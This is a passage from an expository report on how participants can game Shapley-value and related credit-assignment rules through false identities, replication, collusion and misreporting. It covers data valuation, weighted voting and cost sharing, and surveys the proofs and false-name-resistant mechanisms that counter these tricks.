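# Manipulation of Shapley-style credit assignment in multi-agent AI and data valuation

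## How Shapley-style credit works and why extra identities can pay

The Shapley value is a method for dividing a joint gain among the participants who produced it. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1951 as part of cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together and how their members can share the proceeds. Each participant's credit is the rise in value when they join the group, averaged over every order in which the participants could join one at a time. Economists apply the method to markets, and political scientists apply it to voting power. Computer scientists use it and several closely related methods to credit AI agents that work as a team, price training data and share revenue.

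When a formula determines payments, the people being paid have a reason to study it. Some will contribute more. Others may notice that the calculation depends on the number of participants, and that on most platforms a participant is only an account. In this report, an owner is the real person or firm that receives the money. An identity is an account or name through which an owner takes part, and one owner may control several. A player is the unit the rule pays, usually an identity, though it can also be a data point or a group.

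### The Shapley value by hand

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a value function v, which gives the worth v(S) of what any set S of players achieves together. The empty set achieves nothing, so its value is 0. When a player i joins a set S, the value rises by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), and game theorists call this rise the player's marginal contribution to S. The Shapley value of player i is an average of these rises:

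$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which the members of S, and nobody else, arrive before player i. There are n! orders in all, and |S|!(n−|S|−1)! of them meet this condition.

Suppose three suppliers, A, B and C, sell X-ray images to a firm that trains a diagnostic model, and A and B hold the same images. The firm earns 6 with A's images, with B's, or with both, because the second copy adds nothing. It earns 9 with C's images alone and 12 with C's plus A's, B's or both. The suppliers can arrive in six orders, and each row below shows, for one order, how much the earnings rise when each supplier arrives.

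| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7 |

So A and B receive 2.5 each and C receives 7.

The case for paying people this way rests on four properties, or axioms, which Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) state in their modern form in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*. Efficiency means that the payments add up to the value of the full group, as 2.5, 2.5 and 7 add up to 12. Symmetry means that two players who make the same marginal contribution to every set receive the same payment, as A and B do. The null-player axiom means that a player who adds nothing to any set receives nothing. Linearity means that if the same players take part in two games, their payments in the combined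 game are the sums of their payments in the two. Shapley's original list had only three axioms because his version of efficiency already implied that null players receive nothing (Sobolev, *Shapley value*, *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*).

The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties. Suppose a group T produces 1 when all its members are present and 0 otherwise. Players outside T add nothing, so they receive nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency together give each of them an equal share of 1/|T|. Every cooperative game is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines the credit in all of them. The Shapley value therefore takes any gain or loss that arises only when a particular group is complete and divides it equally among the group's members. This is an attractive idea of fairness as long as participants cannot freely add extra identities.

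### Relatives of the Shapley value

Some uses of such a score don't require efficiency. In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) wanted to measure a player's prospects in a game rather than divide money, and they worked out which rules remain without the efficiency axiom. These rules, called semivalues, are weighted averages of a player's marginal contributions in which the weight depends only on the size of the set the player joins.

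By their theorem, every semivalue is player i's average marginal contribution to a random group of the other players. To form the group, a probability t is drawn from a distribution that depends on the semivalue, and each other player joins independently with probability t. If t is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the result is the Shapley value, the only efficient semivalue. If t is always 1/2, every set of other players is equally likely, and the result is the Banzhaf value, a familiar measure of voting power. If t is always 1, all the other players are present, and the result is leave-one-out, the loss of value when one player drops out of the full group.

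In the X-ray example, supplier A can join nobody, B, C, or both, and the earnings rise by 6, 0, 3 and 0 respectively. The average, 2.25, is A's Banzhaf value, and B's is the same. For C, the four rises are 9, 6, 6 and 6, so its Banzhaf value is 6.75. These values add up to 11.25, although the firm earned 12. People who pay by Banzhaf values therefore often rescale them to add up to the total earnings. The raw Banzhaf value is the score as computed (2.25, 2.25, 6.75), and the normalised Banzhaf value is the rescaled one (2.4, 2.4, 7.2).

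Leave-one-out gives C 6 and gives A and B nothing, because if either A or B is dropped, the firm still has the other's copy. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026), which rewards a language model for a group of attempts at the same problem, prefers the Shapley value to leave-one-out for this reason. Under Shapley, attempts that follow the same line of reasoning split the credit for it equally.

### Agents, data and revenue

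Researchers who train teams of agents use the Shapley value to turn a single team reward into a separate training signal for each agent. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the 2020 algorithm SQDDPG among the early examples, and *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies the idea to teams of language-model agents. For training data, Jia (2020), in *What is my data worth?*, treats each data source as a player and the performance of a model trained on a set of sources as that set's value. A commercial example for revenue is Index, which the start-up Parallel Web Systems launched in May 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Parag Agrawal's AI startup wants to pay publishers*, describes it as a way for publishers to earn money when AI agents use their work. According to Parallel's *Introducing Index*, the company calculates the pay by estimating each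 source's Shapley value at the moment an agent does the work. *Compensation Design* (2026) places Index beside a 2024 proposal by Wang, Deng and colleagues to pay copyright owners by Shapley value when their data contributes to generative AI output.

All of these settings rely on estimates, because a game with n players has $2^n$ possible sets, and finding the value of one set can mean training a model from scratch. Twenty data suppliers already give more than a million sets. The usual method is to draw an arrival order at random, add the players one at a time, record how much the value rises with each, and average over many draws. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses 64 random orders. Jia reports that for N players this method needs on the order of N² log N evaluations to keep the error within a set bound, and describes a more efficient one that needs about N(log N)². For a thousand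 players, leaving constant factors aside, that is roughly 7 million evaluations against 48,000. Even so, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes Shapley sampling as intractable for agent teams of industrial size.

Estimating Shapley values from randomly sampled orders doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. In every sampled order, the increases in value as players join add up to the value of the full group, and each player's estimate is correct on average. An owner can therefore expect to gain as much by cheating under the estimate as under the exact formula.

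### Four ways to earn more without adding value

Suppose that A and B in the X-ray example are two accounts belonging to one person. If this owner had used only account A, the game would have had two players. A would have added 6 when arriving first and 3 when arriving after C, so A would have been paid 4.5 and C 7.5. With both accounts, the owner collects 2.5 twice, for a total of 5. The manipulation gain, meaning the total paid to all of an owner's identities divided by the honest payment, is 5/4.5, or about 1.11. The firm has the same images either way, so the extra 0.5 comes out of C's pay.

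Replication means submitting copies or near-copies of one contribution under several identities. Han and colleagues prove that under the Shapley value, a second copy never lowers the owner's total in any game where marginal contributions shrink as sets grow. In a pure split, the owner divides one contribution into non-overlapping parts and submits each from its own account. In collusion, separate owners coordinate, for instance by merging into one player and sharing the payment privately. In misreporting, the owner keeps the same number of identities but sends false information that inflates the value function, as when a participant in joint training exaggerates how much its data helps. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, separate misreporting from the identity attacks they study. The distinction matters because verifying every account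 holder's identity would stop a pure split but would not stop misreporting.

The first two manipulations are hard to detect from the data alone. Burnat and Davidson point out that one owner submitting identical data through two accounts looks the same as two strangers who happen to hold identical data. The X-ray table, for example, would be the same if A and B were strangers.

### One owner against one honest rival

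Two small games show how much an owner can gain. In each, an owner and one honest rival together produce a value of 1.

In the first game, two owners hold the same data. Either owner's data is worth 1 alone, and the two together are still worth 1. Whoever arrives first adds everything and the other adds nothing, so under the Shapley value each receives 1/2. If one owner opens a second account and uploads the same data again, there are three identities, and still only the first to arrive adds anything. Each is first in a third of the orders, so each receives 1/3, and the owner with two accounts receives 2/3 in total.

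In the second game, the data is useful only if all of it is present, like the two halves of a translated text. Either party alone produces nothing, and both together produce 1. The last to arrive completes the set and takes all the credit, so each again receives 1/2. If the owner splits its half between two accounts, three identities have to be present. Each is last in a third of the orders, so the owner again collects 2/3. Burnat and Davidson use this game to prove that a data market that pays every account its exact Shapley value cannot also guarantee that no owner gains by opening more accounts.

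With k identities the owner is first (or last) in k out of every k + 1 orders, and its payment is

$$\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

With three identities the owner receives 3/4, and with nine 9/10, while the honest rival drops to 1/10 for the same contribution. But each additional identity adds less to the owner's pay than the one before. The second adds 1/6, the third 1/12, and the fourth 1/20. If an extra identity costs 0.1 to set up and maintain, the owner stops at two. Burnat and Davidson derive the same kind of stopping point for any fixed cost per identity, so even a modest charge limits the damage if the owner cannot avoid it.

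Splitting does not always increase an owner's total credit. In an additive game, the value of a set is the sum of its members' separate values, so a player's marginal contribution is the same whichever set it joins. An owner who divides data worth 0.6 into parts worth 0.4 and 0.2 receives 0.4 and 0.2, for the same total. This holds for the Shapley value and every other semivalue, because an average of identical numbers does not depend on the weights. The gains in the two games come entirely from interactions between contributions, which overlap in the first game and depend on each other in the second. Overlap and dependence are both common in data, since data from different suppliers often repeats the same information and some data is of little use without its counterpart.

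### Why a different formula does not help by itself

The k/(k + 1) result follows from just two of the four axioms, so replacing Shapley's weights with others that satisfy those two would not change it.

Suppose the owner holds k identities and the honest rival holds one. In the first game, a set has value 1 if it contains at least one identity. In the second, a set has value 1 only if it contains all k + 1. In both games, a set's value depends only on how many identities it contains, so symmetry requires that all k + 1 identities receive the same credit, p. Efficiency requires that the credits add up to the total value, 1, so p = 1/(k + 1). The owner's k identities therefore receive k/(k + 1) in total.

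This argument applies to any rule that pays out the whole value and treats accounts with equal contributions alike, including one that splits the pot equally among accounts. It does not depend on averages, arrival orders, null players or linearity. To remove the gain, the payer can hold back part of the value, pay accounts unequally based on evidence of who created the data first, or treat groups of accounts as the players, using evidence of provenance (where a contribution came from and who owns it). Each option gives something up, and which loss is acceptable depends on the market.

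The manipulation gain is larger when there are more rivals. By the same argument, a manipulator who uses k identities in a market of n owners raises its share from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1), so the manipulation gain is nk/(n + k − 1). Two identities multiply the owner's pay by 1.33 against one rival and by 1.82 in a market of ten owners, where five identities multiply it by 3.57. As the market grows, the gain approaches k, so in a large market an owner with five identities earns nearly five times its honest share.

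### Banzhaf and leave-one-out on the same two games

The argument above does not apply to semivalues other than Shapley's, because they do not have to be efficient, and the raw Banzhaf value does not reward extra identities in either game. In the first game, an identity adds value only if none of the other k identities is present. In the second, it adds value only if all of them are. Each condition holds for one of the $2^k$ subsets of the other identities, so each identity scores $1/2^k$ and the owner's total is $k/2^k$. That total is 1/2 with one or two identities, 3/8 with three and 1/4 with four.

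| Rule | One identity | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, both games | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Raw Banzhaf, both games | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Normalised Banzhaf, both games | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Leave-one-out, same data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out, every part needed | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The Banzhaf value is in fact the only semivalue that withstands both games, and the proof takes a few lines with the probability t from earlier. An owner with two identities faces one rival, so each identity has two others to contend with. In the first game both must be absent, which has probability (1 − t)², and in the second both must be present, which has probability t². Write E for the average over the way a semivalue chooses t. For the second identity to bring no gain, the rule must satisfy

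$$2\,E[(1-t)^2]\le E[1-t]\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\,E[t^2]\le E[t].$$

Adding the two inequalities gives E[t² + (1 − t)²] ≤ 1/2. Since t² + (1 − t)² equals 1/2 + 2(t − 1/2)², it is larger than 1/2 unless t is exactly 1/2. So t must always be 1/2, which gives the Banzhaf value. Any other choice of weights allows a profit in at least one of the two games.

This protection has drawbacks. When the owner uses two identities, the three raw scores add up to only 3/4, so a quarter of the value goes to nobody. The honest rival's score falls from 1/2 to 1/4, so the owner can halve the rival's pay even though the second account earns the owner nothing extra. In other games the scores add up to more than the value produced. If any two of three players can produce a value of 1, each has a raw Banzhaf value of 1/2, and the payer owes 3/2 for something worth 1.

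A rule that pays a player less for splitting also pays players more for merging, because merging reverses a split. For example, four honest owners whose parts are all necessary each have a raw Banzhaf value of 1/8. If three of them merge into a single player, their joint payment rises from 3/8 to 1/2, so the rule that deters false accounts also gives real firms a reason to collude. Two owners who merge gain nothing, because the Banzhaf value of a merged pair always equals the sum of their separate values. Han and colleagues list this property, called 2-efficiency, among the axioms that characterise the Banzhaf value.

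Normalising is the obvious way to recover the missing quarter, but it removes the protection. Rescaled scores add up to the full value and still treat equal identities equally, so the efficiency-and-symmetry argument applies again and the owner again gets k/(k + 1). The X-ray owner's two accounts have raw Banzhaf values of 2.25 each, for a total of 4.5, which equals the honest payment. After normalisation they receive 2.4 each, for a total of 4.8. A platform that divides a fixed pot in proportion to Banzhaf scores is normalising, even if it doesn't use the term, so Burnat and Davidson insist on labelling the raw and normalised versions separately.

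Leave-one-out goes to opposite extremes in the two games. When the data is identical, it pays the owner 0 for any number of copies. This discourages copying, but an honest owner also gets 0 if somebody else holds the same data. When every part is necessary, removing any one identity destroys the whole value of 1, so each identity scores 1 and an owner with k parts collects k. With three parts, the owner collects 3 and the rival 1, for a joint product worth 1. No payer could sustain that for long, and scaling the four payments down to fit the budget would again give the owner 3/4.

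## Splitting votes and hiding skills: the first studies of false names

Political scientists knew by the 1970s that a bloc of votes can gain power by splitting in two, which they called the paradox of size. Computer scientists encountered the same problem in the 2000s while designing systems in which software agents with different owners pool their resources and share the proceeds, since one owner can pose as several agents on the internet. They worked out how much such an owner could gain, then looked for payment rules that would remove the gain.

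### Power in a weighted vote

A weighted voting game gives each player a weight and sets a quota. A coalition (any set of players) wins if its total weight reaches the quota, and the value function is 1 for winning coalitions and 0 for the rest. The weights may be seats in a parliament, or the money, time or battery power that agents put into a task. Game theorists write the quota first, so [11; 8, 8, 1, 2] is a game with a quota of 11 and four players.

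The Shapley–Shubik index is the Shapley value of such a game. When the players arrive one at a time, the player whose weight brings the total to the quota is pivotal. A player's index is the share of arrival orders in which it is pivotal. Weight and power can differ a good deal. In the game above, the players of weight 1 and weight 2 have the same index.

Bachrach and Elkind (2008) use this game in *Divide and Conquer* to show that a player can raise its index by splitting. The player of weight 2 is pivotal only if it arrives third, after the player of weight 1 and one of the two players of weight 8. That happens in 4 of the 24 orders, so its index is 1/6. If it splits into two identities of weight 1, there are five players, and each new identity is pivotal only if it arrives fourth, after one player of weight 8 and the two others of weight 1. That happens in 12 of the 120 orders, so the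 owner's total index is 24/120, or 1/5, and the manipulation gain is 1.2. The honest player of weight 1 loses, with its index dropping from 1/6 to 1/10, while the two players of weight 8 each rise from 1/3 to 7/20.

*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2011) shows that a split can also backfire. In [5; 2, 2, 2], any two players reach only 4, so all three are needed to win and each has an index of 1/3. Suppose one of them splits into two identities of weight 1. The other two players can now win with either identity. Each identity is pivotal only when it arrives third, after both players of weight 2, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders. Each therefore has an index of 1/12, and the owner's total falls from 1/3 to 1/6.

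### How far a split can move the index

Bachrach and Elkind proved exact limits on how much a player can gain or lose by splitting into two identities. In a game of n players, the two identities together have between 2/(n + 1) and 2n/(n + 1) times the player's original Shapley–Shubik index.

The lower limit comes from counting pivotal orders. In any order where the original player was pivotal, the two identities can take its place, one directly after the other. One of them is then pivotal whichever comes first, so each old pivotal order yields at least two new ones. The extra player multiplies the total number of orders by n + 1, so the owner keeps at least 2/(n + 1) of what it had.

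The upper limit comes from counting orders. When the other n − 1 players are lined up, they leave n gaps, including the two ends. An identity can be pivotal only in a gap where the original player would have been pivotal. For each such gap, there are at most 2n ways to place the pair with a pivotal identity in that gap. Both identities can go there, in either order, or either one can go there with the other in one of the remaining n − 1 gaps. Each order in which the original player was pivotal therefore accounts for at most 2n pivotal orders after the split. Since the split also multiplies the total number of orders by n + 1, the player's share of pivotal orders grows by a factor of at most 2n/(n + 1).

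Both limits are reached in games whose quotas differ by only one vote. If n players have weight 2 each and the quota is 2n, everyone's vote is necessary, and a player who splits in two gains the maximum, the same factor that the general formula for k identities gives when k = 2. If the quota is 2n − 1, the player suffers the maximum loss. With ten players, the same split multiplies the player's power by 1.82 in the first game and by 0.18 in the second.

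For the Banzhaf index, Aziz and colleagues study the normalised version, because they have a fixed payoff to share out. Splitting into two identities can at most double a player's index, and the player of weight 2 in [n − 1; 1, …, 1, 2] comes close to this when n is large. Splitting can also lower the index. They prove that the owner always keeps at least 1/n of its original index, though they don't know whether any split is that bad. Their worst example has 100 players, one with weight 200 and 99 with weight 1, and a quota of 150. The big player is a dictator with an index of 1. If it splits into two identities of weight 100, neither can win alone, and the owner's normalised Banzhaf index falls to about 0.2.

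The same split can lower a player's share under Shapley–Shubik and raise it under the normalised Banzhaf index. In [5; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1], the player of weight 2 has a share of 2/5 under Shapley–Shubik and 5/17 under Banzhaf. If it splits into two identities of weight 1, all six identities are alike, so its two identities together receive 1/3 under either rule.

The raw Banzhaf score of a merged pair equals the sum of its parts' scores, so a two-way split changes a player's normalised index only through rescaling. This equality can fail with three or more identities. A player of weight 3 facing a quota of 2 wins alone and has a raw score of 1, but if it splits into three identities of weight 1, each scores 1/2, for a total of 3/2.

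### Finding a profitable split

An owner can lose most of its power through a careless split, so a manipulator has to know which splits would increase its power. Aziz and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a split exists is NP-hard for both indices. A method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve many famous problems for which no quick method is known.

Their proof for the Banzhaf index turns one of those problems, deciding whether a list of whole numbers divides into two groups with equal sums, into a voting game. Each number becomes a player whose weight is eight times that number. The manipulator has weight 2, and the quota is 2 more than half the other players' total weight. Because the other weights are all multiples of eight, the manipulator is pivotal only for a coalition that weighs exactly half that total, and such a coalition exists only if the list divides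 evenly. If it does, splitting into two players of weight 1 always raises the manipulator's index. If it doesn't, the manipulator has no power before or after the split. Deciding whether the split helps is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether the list divides evenly.

Rey and Rothe (2013), in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time*, showed that the problem is probably harder still. They proved that it is hard for PP under the Shapley–Shubik and raw Banzhaf indices. PP is a class of problems that involve deciding whether more than half of an enormous number of cases meet some condition. They also proved that the problem is no harder than PP when the number of false identities is fixed.

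These results give a payer little protection, though, because they concern the worst case, and the number problem is hard only when the numbers are very large. When the weights are modest, a program can try the splits one by one. Aziz and colleagues did this on randomly generated games with 5 to 24 players and weights averaging 200, considering only whole-number splits into two identities and estimating each index from sampled orders or coalitions. Their program found at least one profitable split in over 95.5% of the games under the Shapley–Shubik index and in over 92.5% under the Banzhaf index.

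Most individual splits hurt the owner, with fewer than 40% profitable under Shapley–Shubik and fewer than 45% under Banzhaf. An owner who splits blindly will therefore probably lose, but one who uses a computer to choose the split will probably gain. The program was given every player's weight and the quota, however, so an owner who has to guess them is closer to splitting blindly.

Using more names is not always better. In the weighted voting game [6; 5, 5], each player has an index of 1/2. A player who splits into any two whole-number parts gets a total of 1/3. If the same player splits into five identities of weight 1, its rival can win with any one of them and is pivotal unless it arrives first, so the rival's index is 5/6 and the splitter's total is 1/6.

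### Value that depends on skills

Splitting is convenient to study in weighted voting because the weights determine what each part of a player is worth. In most cooperative games, v(S) is defined only for sets of players, so it doesn't determine what half a player could achieve. *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) avoided this problem by attaching value to skills, which can be any ability or resource. The value of a group depends only on which skills its members have between them.

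The payer, called the mechanism designer, knows in advance a list T of every skill that anyone might bring and the value of every combination of those skills. The designer does not know how many owners there are or which skills each has. Owners declare their skills, and the designer divides the resulting value. An owner may spread its skills over several identities, pool them with other owners' skills under one identity, or keep some of them secret. It can't invent a skill, because the group would discover the lie when it tried to use that skill. Two identities can't declare the same skill, so the model covers pure splits but not replication.

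Yokoo and colleagues tested four ways of dividing the value: the Shapley value, the core, the least core and the nucleolus. The core is the set of all divisions that pay out everything and give every group at least what it could earn on its own, so that no group has a reason to leave. The least core raises or lowers that minimum by the same amount for every group, to the highest level that some division can still meet. The nucleolus is a single division from the least core, and it always exists. In the two projects below, the least core contains only one division, so it gives the same payments as the nucleolus.

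Suppose first that a project needs skills a, b and c, and is worth 1 with all of them and nothing otherwise. Owner 1 has a, and owner 2 has b and c. As in the earlier game, every part is necessary, so owner 2 raises its Shapley pay from 1/2 to 2/3 by declaring b and c under separate names. The nucleolus gives the same payments. The core permits any division of the 1 whether owner 2 uses one name or two, so it does not prevent this gain. Yokoo and colleagues used this example to prove that no efficient and symmetric rule is false-name-proof, meaning that no owner gains by using more names.

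If the project instead needs a and either b or c, and each has a separate owner, the Shapley value gives 2/3 to a and 1/6 each to b and c. The core contains a single division, which is also the nucleolus: 1 for a and nothing for the others, because a's owner can always threaten to work with whichever of b and c is cheaper. If the owners of b and c pose as one identity, that threat disappears and both sides are indispensable again. The pair's pay rises from 1/3 to 1/2 under the Shapley value and from 0 to 1/2 under the nucleolus.

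One repair is to treat each skill as a player, compute the payments over skills, and give each identity the sum for the skills it declared. The payments then don't depend on which names the skills are declared under, so neither false names nor collusion can change anyone's total. But an owner can now gain by hiding skills. If one owner holds both b and c in the second project, it receives 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. If it hides c, the designer sees only a and b, which are equally necessary, and pays 1/2 for b. The owner earns more because b and c are substitutes, and declaring both lowers their combined payment.

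### The anonymity-proof core

Yokoo and colleagues therefore looked for a rule that resists all three manipulations. Their designer commits in advance to a payment for each skill in every combination of skills that owners might declare, and each identity receives the total for the skills it declares. For every declared set, the payments must lie in the core of the game played over those skills. An owner must also never receive more by declaring fewer skills.

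They call the rules that satisfy both conditions the anonymity-proof core. They proved that these are exactly the rules with six properties: payments don't depend on names, no group would earn more by leaving, the payments add up to the whole value, and players never gain by using false names, colluding or hiding skills.

In the project where a needs b or c, only one rule qualifies. It pays a the full 1 whenever a partner is present and always pays b and c nothing. The owner of b and c then has no reason to hide c, since b would still earn nothing. The rule is harsh on this owner, because a cannot succeed without them, and it would be just as harsh if b were the only partner present.

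In other games no rule qualifies. If any two of three skills are worth 1, for instance, each pair must receive at least 1, so the three together must receive at least 3/2, but there is only 1 to share. Yokoo and colleagues also found a four-skill game in which every possible declared set has a core and the anonymity-proof core is still empty, because the ban on hiding skills can't hold across all the sets. For such cases they define a least anonymity-proof core, which lets groups receive less than they could earn alone, by the smallest margin that makes a rule possible. It always exists and still protects against all three manipulations, but some groups may prefer to work on their own.

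### The anonymity-proof Shapley value

A designer who uses the anonymity-proof core has to settle payments for every set of skills that might turn up, which means on the order of n × 2ⁿ numbers for n skills. Three years later, Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, offered a rule that needs only n. First, the designer computes the Shapley value of every skill on the full list T, whether or not anyone has it. Write φ_s(T) for the result for skill s. When owners declare a set S, the designer divides its value v(S) among the declared skills in proportion to those fixed numbers:

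$$\pi(s,S)=v(S)\,\frac{\phi_s(T)}{\sum_{t\in S}\phi_t(T)}$$

Each identity then receives the sum for its skills.

In the second project, the fixed numbers are 2/3 for a and 1/6 each for b and c. An owner who declares b and c receives 1/3. If the owner hides c, the declared skills are a and b, and b receives 1/6 divided by 5/6, or 1/5, of the total value of 1. Hiding a skill now lowers the owner's pay, and the reason is general. The value to be shared can't rise when a skill is missing, and the owner's fraction of it shrinks because the hidden skill's number is subtracted from both the owner's part and the total. The table gives this owner's pay under each of the rules so far.

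| Rule | Declares b and c | Uses two names | Hides c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value over identities | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value over skills | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Anonymity-proof core | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anonymity-proof Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |

The rule still pays out the whole value, so it has to give up another property. Ohta and colleagues prove that no rule can pay out everything, prevent owners from gaining by hiding skills, and also pay nothing to a declared skill that adds nothing to the others present. Take four skills worth 1 together, where any three are also worth 1, and of the pairs only {a, b} and {c, d} are worth 1. If only a, b and d are declared, d adds nothing, so a and b must share the whole 1. An owner of a, b and c could therefore get 1 by hiding c, so it must receive at least 1 when all four skills are declared. The same argument applies to every other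 set of three. Adding up the four requirements counts each skill three times, so the four payments must total at least 4/3, but there is only 1 to pay out.

Ohta and colleagues therefore keep the null-player, symmetry and linearity axioms in a weaker form, tied to the full list T. A skill that adds nothing anywhere on the list always earns nothing, and two skills that are interchangeable across the whole list always earn the same. Linearity holds when owners declare the entire list. They also require that when some skills are absent, the largest proportional rise in any remaining skill's payment be as small as possible, which forces the remaining skills to keep their relative shares. They prove that only their rule has all these properties and pays out everything.

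To prevent manipulation, the anonymity-proof rule pays some honest owners less than the ordinary Shapley value would. Suppose that an owner has only b and nobody has c. This owner and the owner of a are equally indispensable, so the ordinary Shapley value would pay each 1/2. The anonymity-proof rule pays the owner of b only 1/5, because c is on the list and the designer can't tell an owner who lacks c from one who is hiding it. Ohta and colleagues measured how far the rule departs from the ordinary Shapley value over the same declared skills in randomly generated games with 3 to 12 skills. On a scale from 0 (identical payments) to 1 (completely different payments), the average difference was about 0.1.

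The rule that protects against false names removes the reason to split by paying every owner from the start what a splitter would have earned. In the first project, where all three skills are indispensable, the owner of b and c receives 2/3 under one name or two. The other owner is just as indispensable but gets 1/3, so the rule no longer treats owners symmetrically. The shares also depend on how the designer lists the skills. If the designer had counted b and c as one skill, each owner would have received 1/2. Letting participants define their own skills makes the manipulation possible again.

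The method needs relatively little computation by the standards of the field. The designer does one Shapley calculation over the full list of skills, which is as hard as usual, and then each declared set takes a number of steps proportional to n. With 20 skills, the designer stores 20 numbers, compared with about 21 million for the anonymity-proof core.

### Sharing a cost

When a group shares a cost, each identity pays instead of receiving, so adding identities raises the owner's share of the bill. An owner with k of k + 1 equal shares pays k/(k + 1) of it. *On the optimality of Shapley value mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (Mazorra, 2023) shows that false names can still benefit their owner. An excludable public good, such as a subscription platform, costs the same however many people use it, and its operator can keep non-payers out.

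Let the good cost 1. Under the Shapley mechanism, each player bids the most it would pay. The operator finds the largest k for which the k-th highest bid is at least 1/k. The k highest bidders get access and pay 1/k each. If each player has only one identity, no player can do better than to bid what access is worth to it.

Suppose that access is worth slightly more than 1 to one player and slightly less than 1/3 to each of two others. The two won't pay a third of the cost, so the first player pays the full cost of 1. But if the first player bids 1/4 under each of two names, all four bids are at least 1/4, so all four identities get in and pay 1/4 each. The first player then pays 1/2 instead of 1, and the other two also gain because they each pay 1/4 for something worth almost 1/3 to them. Extra bids never raise anyone else's price in this mechanism, whereas the manipulator's gain in the data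 and voting games came out of other people's pay.

The trick works only when the lower price brings in players who would otherwise have stayed out. If two players both value access at 1, each pays 1/2, but a player who adds a false name pays 2/3 for the two names together. So whether a player should use a second name depends on what they believe about the others' bids.

Mazorra measures the damage by social cost, which is the cost of the good plus the value of access to everyone left out. Without false names, the Shapley mechanism's social cost is never more than Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times the lowest possible. No deterministic mechanism that exactly covers the cost and treats equal bids equally has a better worst case. A false-name-proof mechanism has a worst case of at least (n + 1)/2 times the lowest possible if it is deterministic, ignores names, rewards honest bidding, never charges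 anyone more than their bid, always covers the cost and meets a mild continuity condition. For 100 players, that is at least 50.5 times, compared with at most about 5.2 times for the Shapley mechanism without false names.

One mechanism achieves this limit. If two or more people bid at least 1/2, it charges each of them 1/2, and it charges a lone buyer 1. Bidding under a second name doesn't help, because two names pay 1 in total. But if access is worth almost 1 to one player and almost 1/2 to each of the others, nobody gets in and almost all the value is wasted. When many people get in, the operator collects far more than the good costs.

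The Shapley mechanism avoids this waste by tolerating false names. Mazorra shows that a sensible owner always bids its true value v under one name, because leaving that bid out never helps and sometimes loses it access. In the example above, bidding slightly more than 1 and then 1/4 earns the same discount as bidding 1/4 twice, without the risk of being shut out if the other two stay away. The owner has no reason to bid more than v/2 under a second name, v/3 under a third, and so on. Everyone who would have got in under honest bidding therefore still gets in. Any newcomers value access at least as much as the extra cost they bring, so the social cost is never higher than under honest bidding. The mechanism keeps its worst case of Hₙ even though it is not false-name-proof, and in that sense it remains optimal.

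Mazorra proves this for any cost that depends only on the number of users and rises by less with each new user. The proof assumes that owners avoid strategies that another strategy always matches or beats, that they think any combination of rival bids is possible, and that bids stay secret until everyone has bid. *On the optimality of Shapley mechanism under Sybil strategies* (Mazorra Roig, 2023), the first version of the analysis, proposes a way to keep bids secret on a public blockchain. Players submit a locked bid with a deposit, perhaps as large as the cost of the good, and open their bids only after the deadline. Anyone who refuses to open a bid loses the deposit.

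## Collusion among players whose identities are known

A payer who verifies every participant's identity can stop one owner from posing as several, but verified participants can still collude. They can misreport which of them did what, sign contracts to act as one, or pay others to take part or stay away. The Shapley value is immune to one kind of misreporting, but contracts and payments to others can still change the payments it assigns.

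### Moving credit within a group

Basteck and Huettner's *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) gives the example of a company that advertises through search ads, display ads and email. The value of a set of channels is a score for the customers it wins. Email alone scores −10, because people treat it as spam. Email and display ads together score 1, email and search ads 40, and all three channels 54. The managers of search and email want to raise their combined Shapley value.

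Suppose 12 of the pair's 40 points come from follow-up emails sent after a search, and the managers credit these points to email alone. Email's own score rises from −10 to 2, and the score for email with display ads rises from 1 to 13, but the pair still scores 40. The table compares this internal reallocation with two other manipulations. The scores that don't involve email never change.

| | True scores | Internal reallocation | Outsider affected | Underreporting |
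|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | −10 | 2 | 2 | −10 |
| Email and display | 1 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Email and search | 40 | 40 | 40 | 28 |
| All three | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Change in email's pay | | +6 | +4 | −2 |
| Change in search's pay | | −6 | −2 | −2 |
| Change in display's pay | | 0 | −2 | +4 |

When the pair reallocates internally, email gains exactly what search loses. An outsider's Shapley value depends only on its own marginal contributions, so if those and the total payout stay the same, the group's share does too. The pair loses 4 points by underreporting because each member appears to add less to the other, and display ads appear to add more to the pair.

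The pair does gain, by 2 points, if the managers raise email's own score but leave the combined score for email and display ads at 1. This makes display ads look worse, since their marginal contribution to email drops from 11 to −1.

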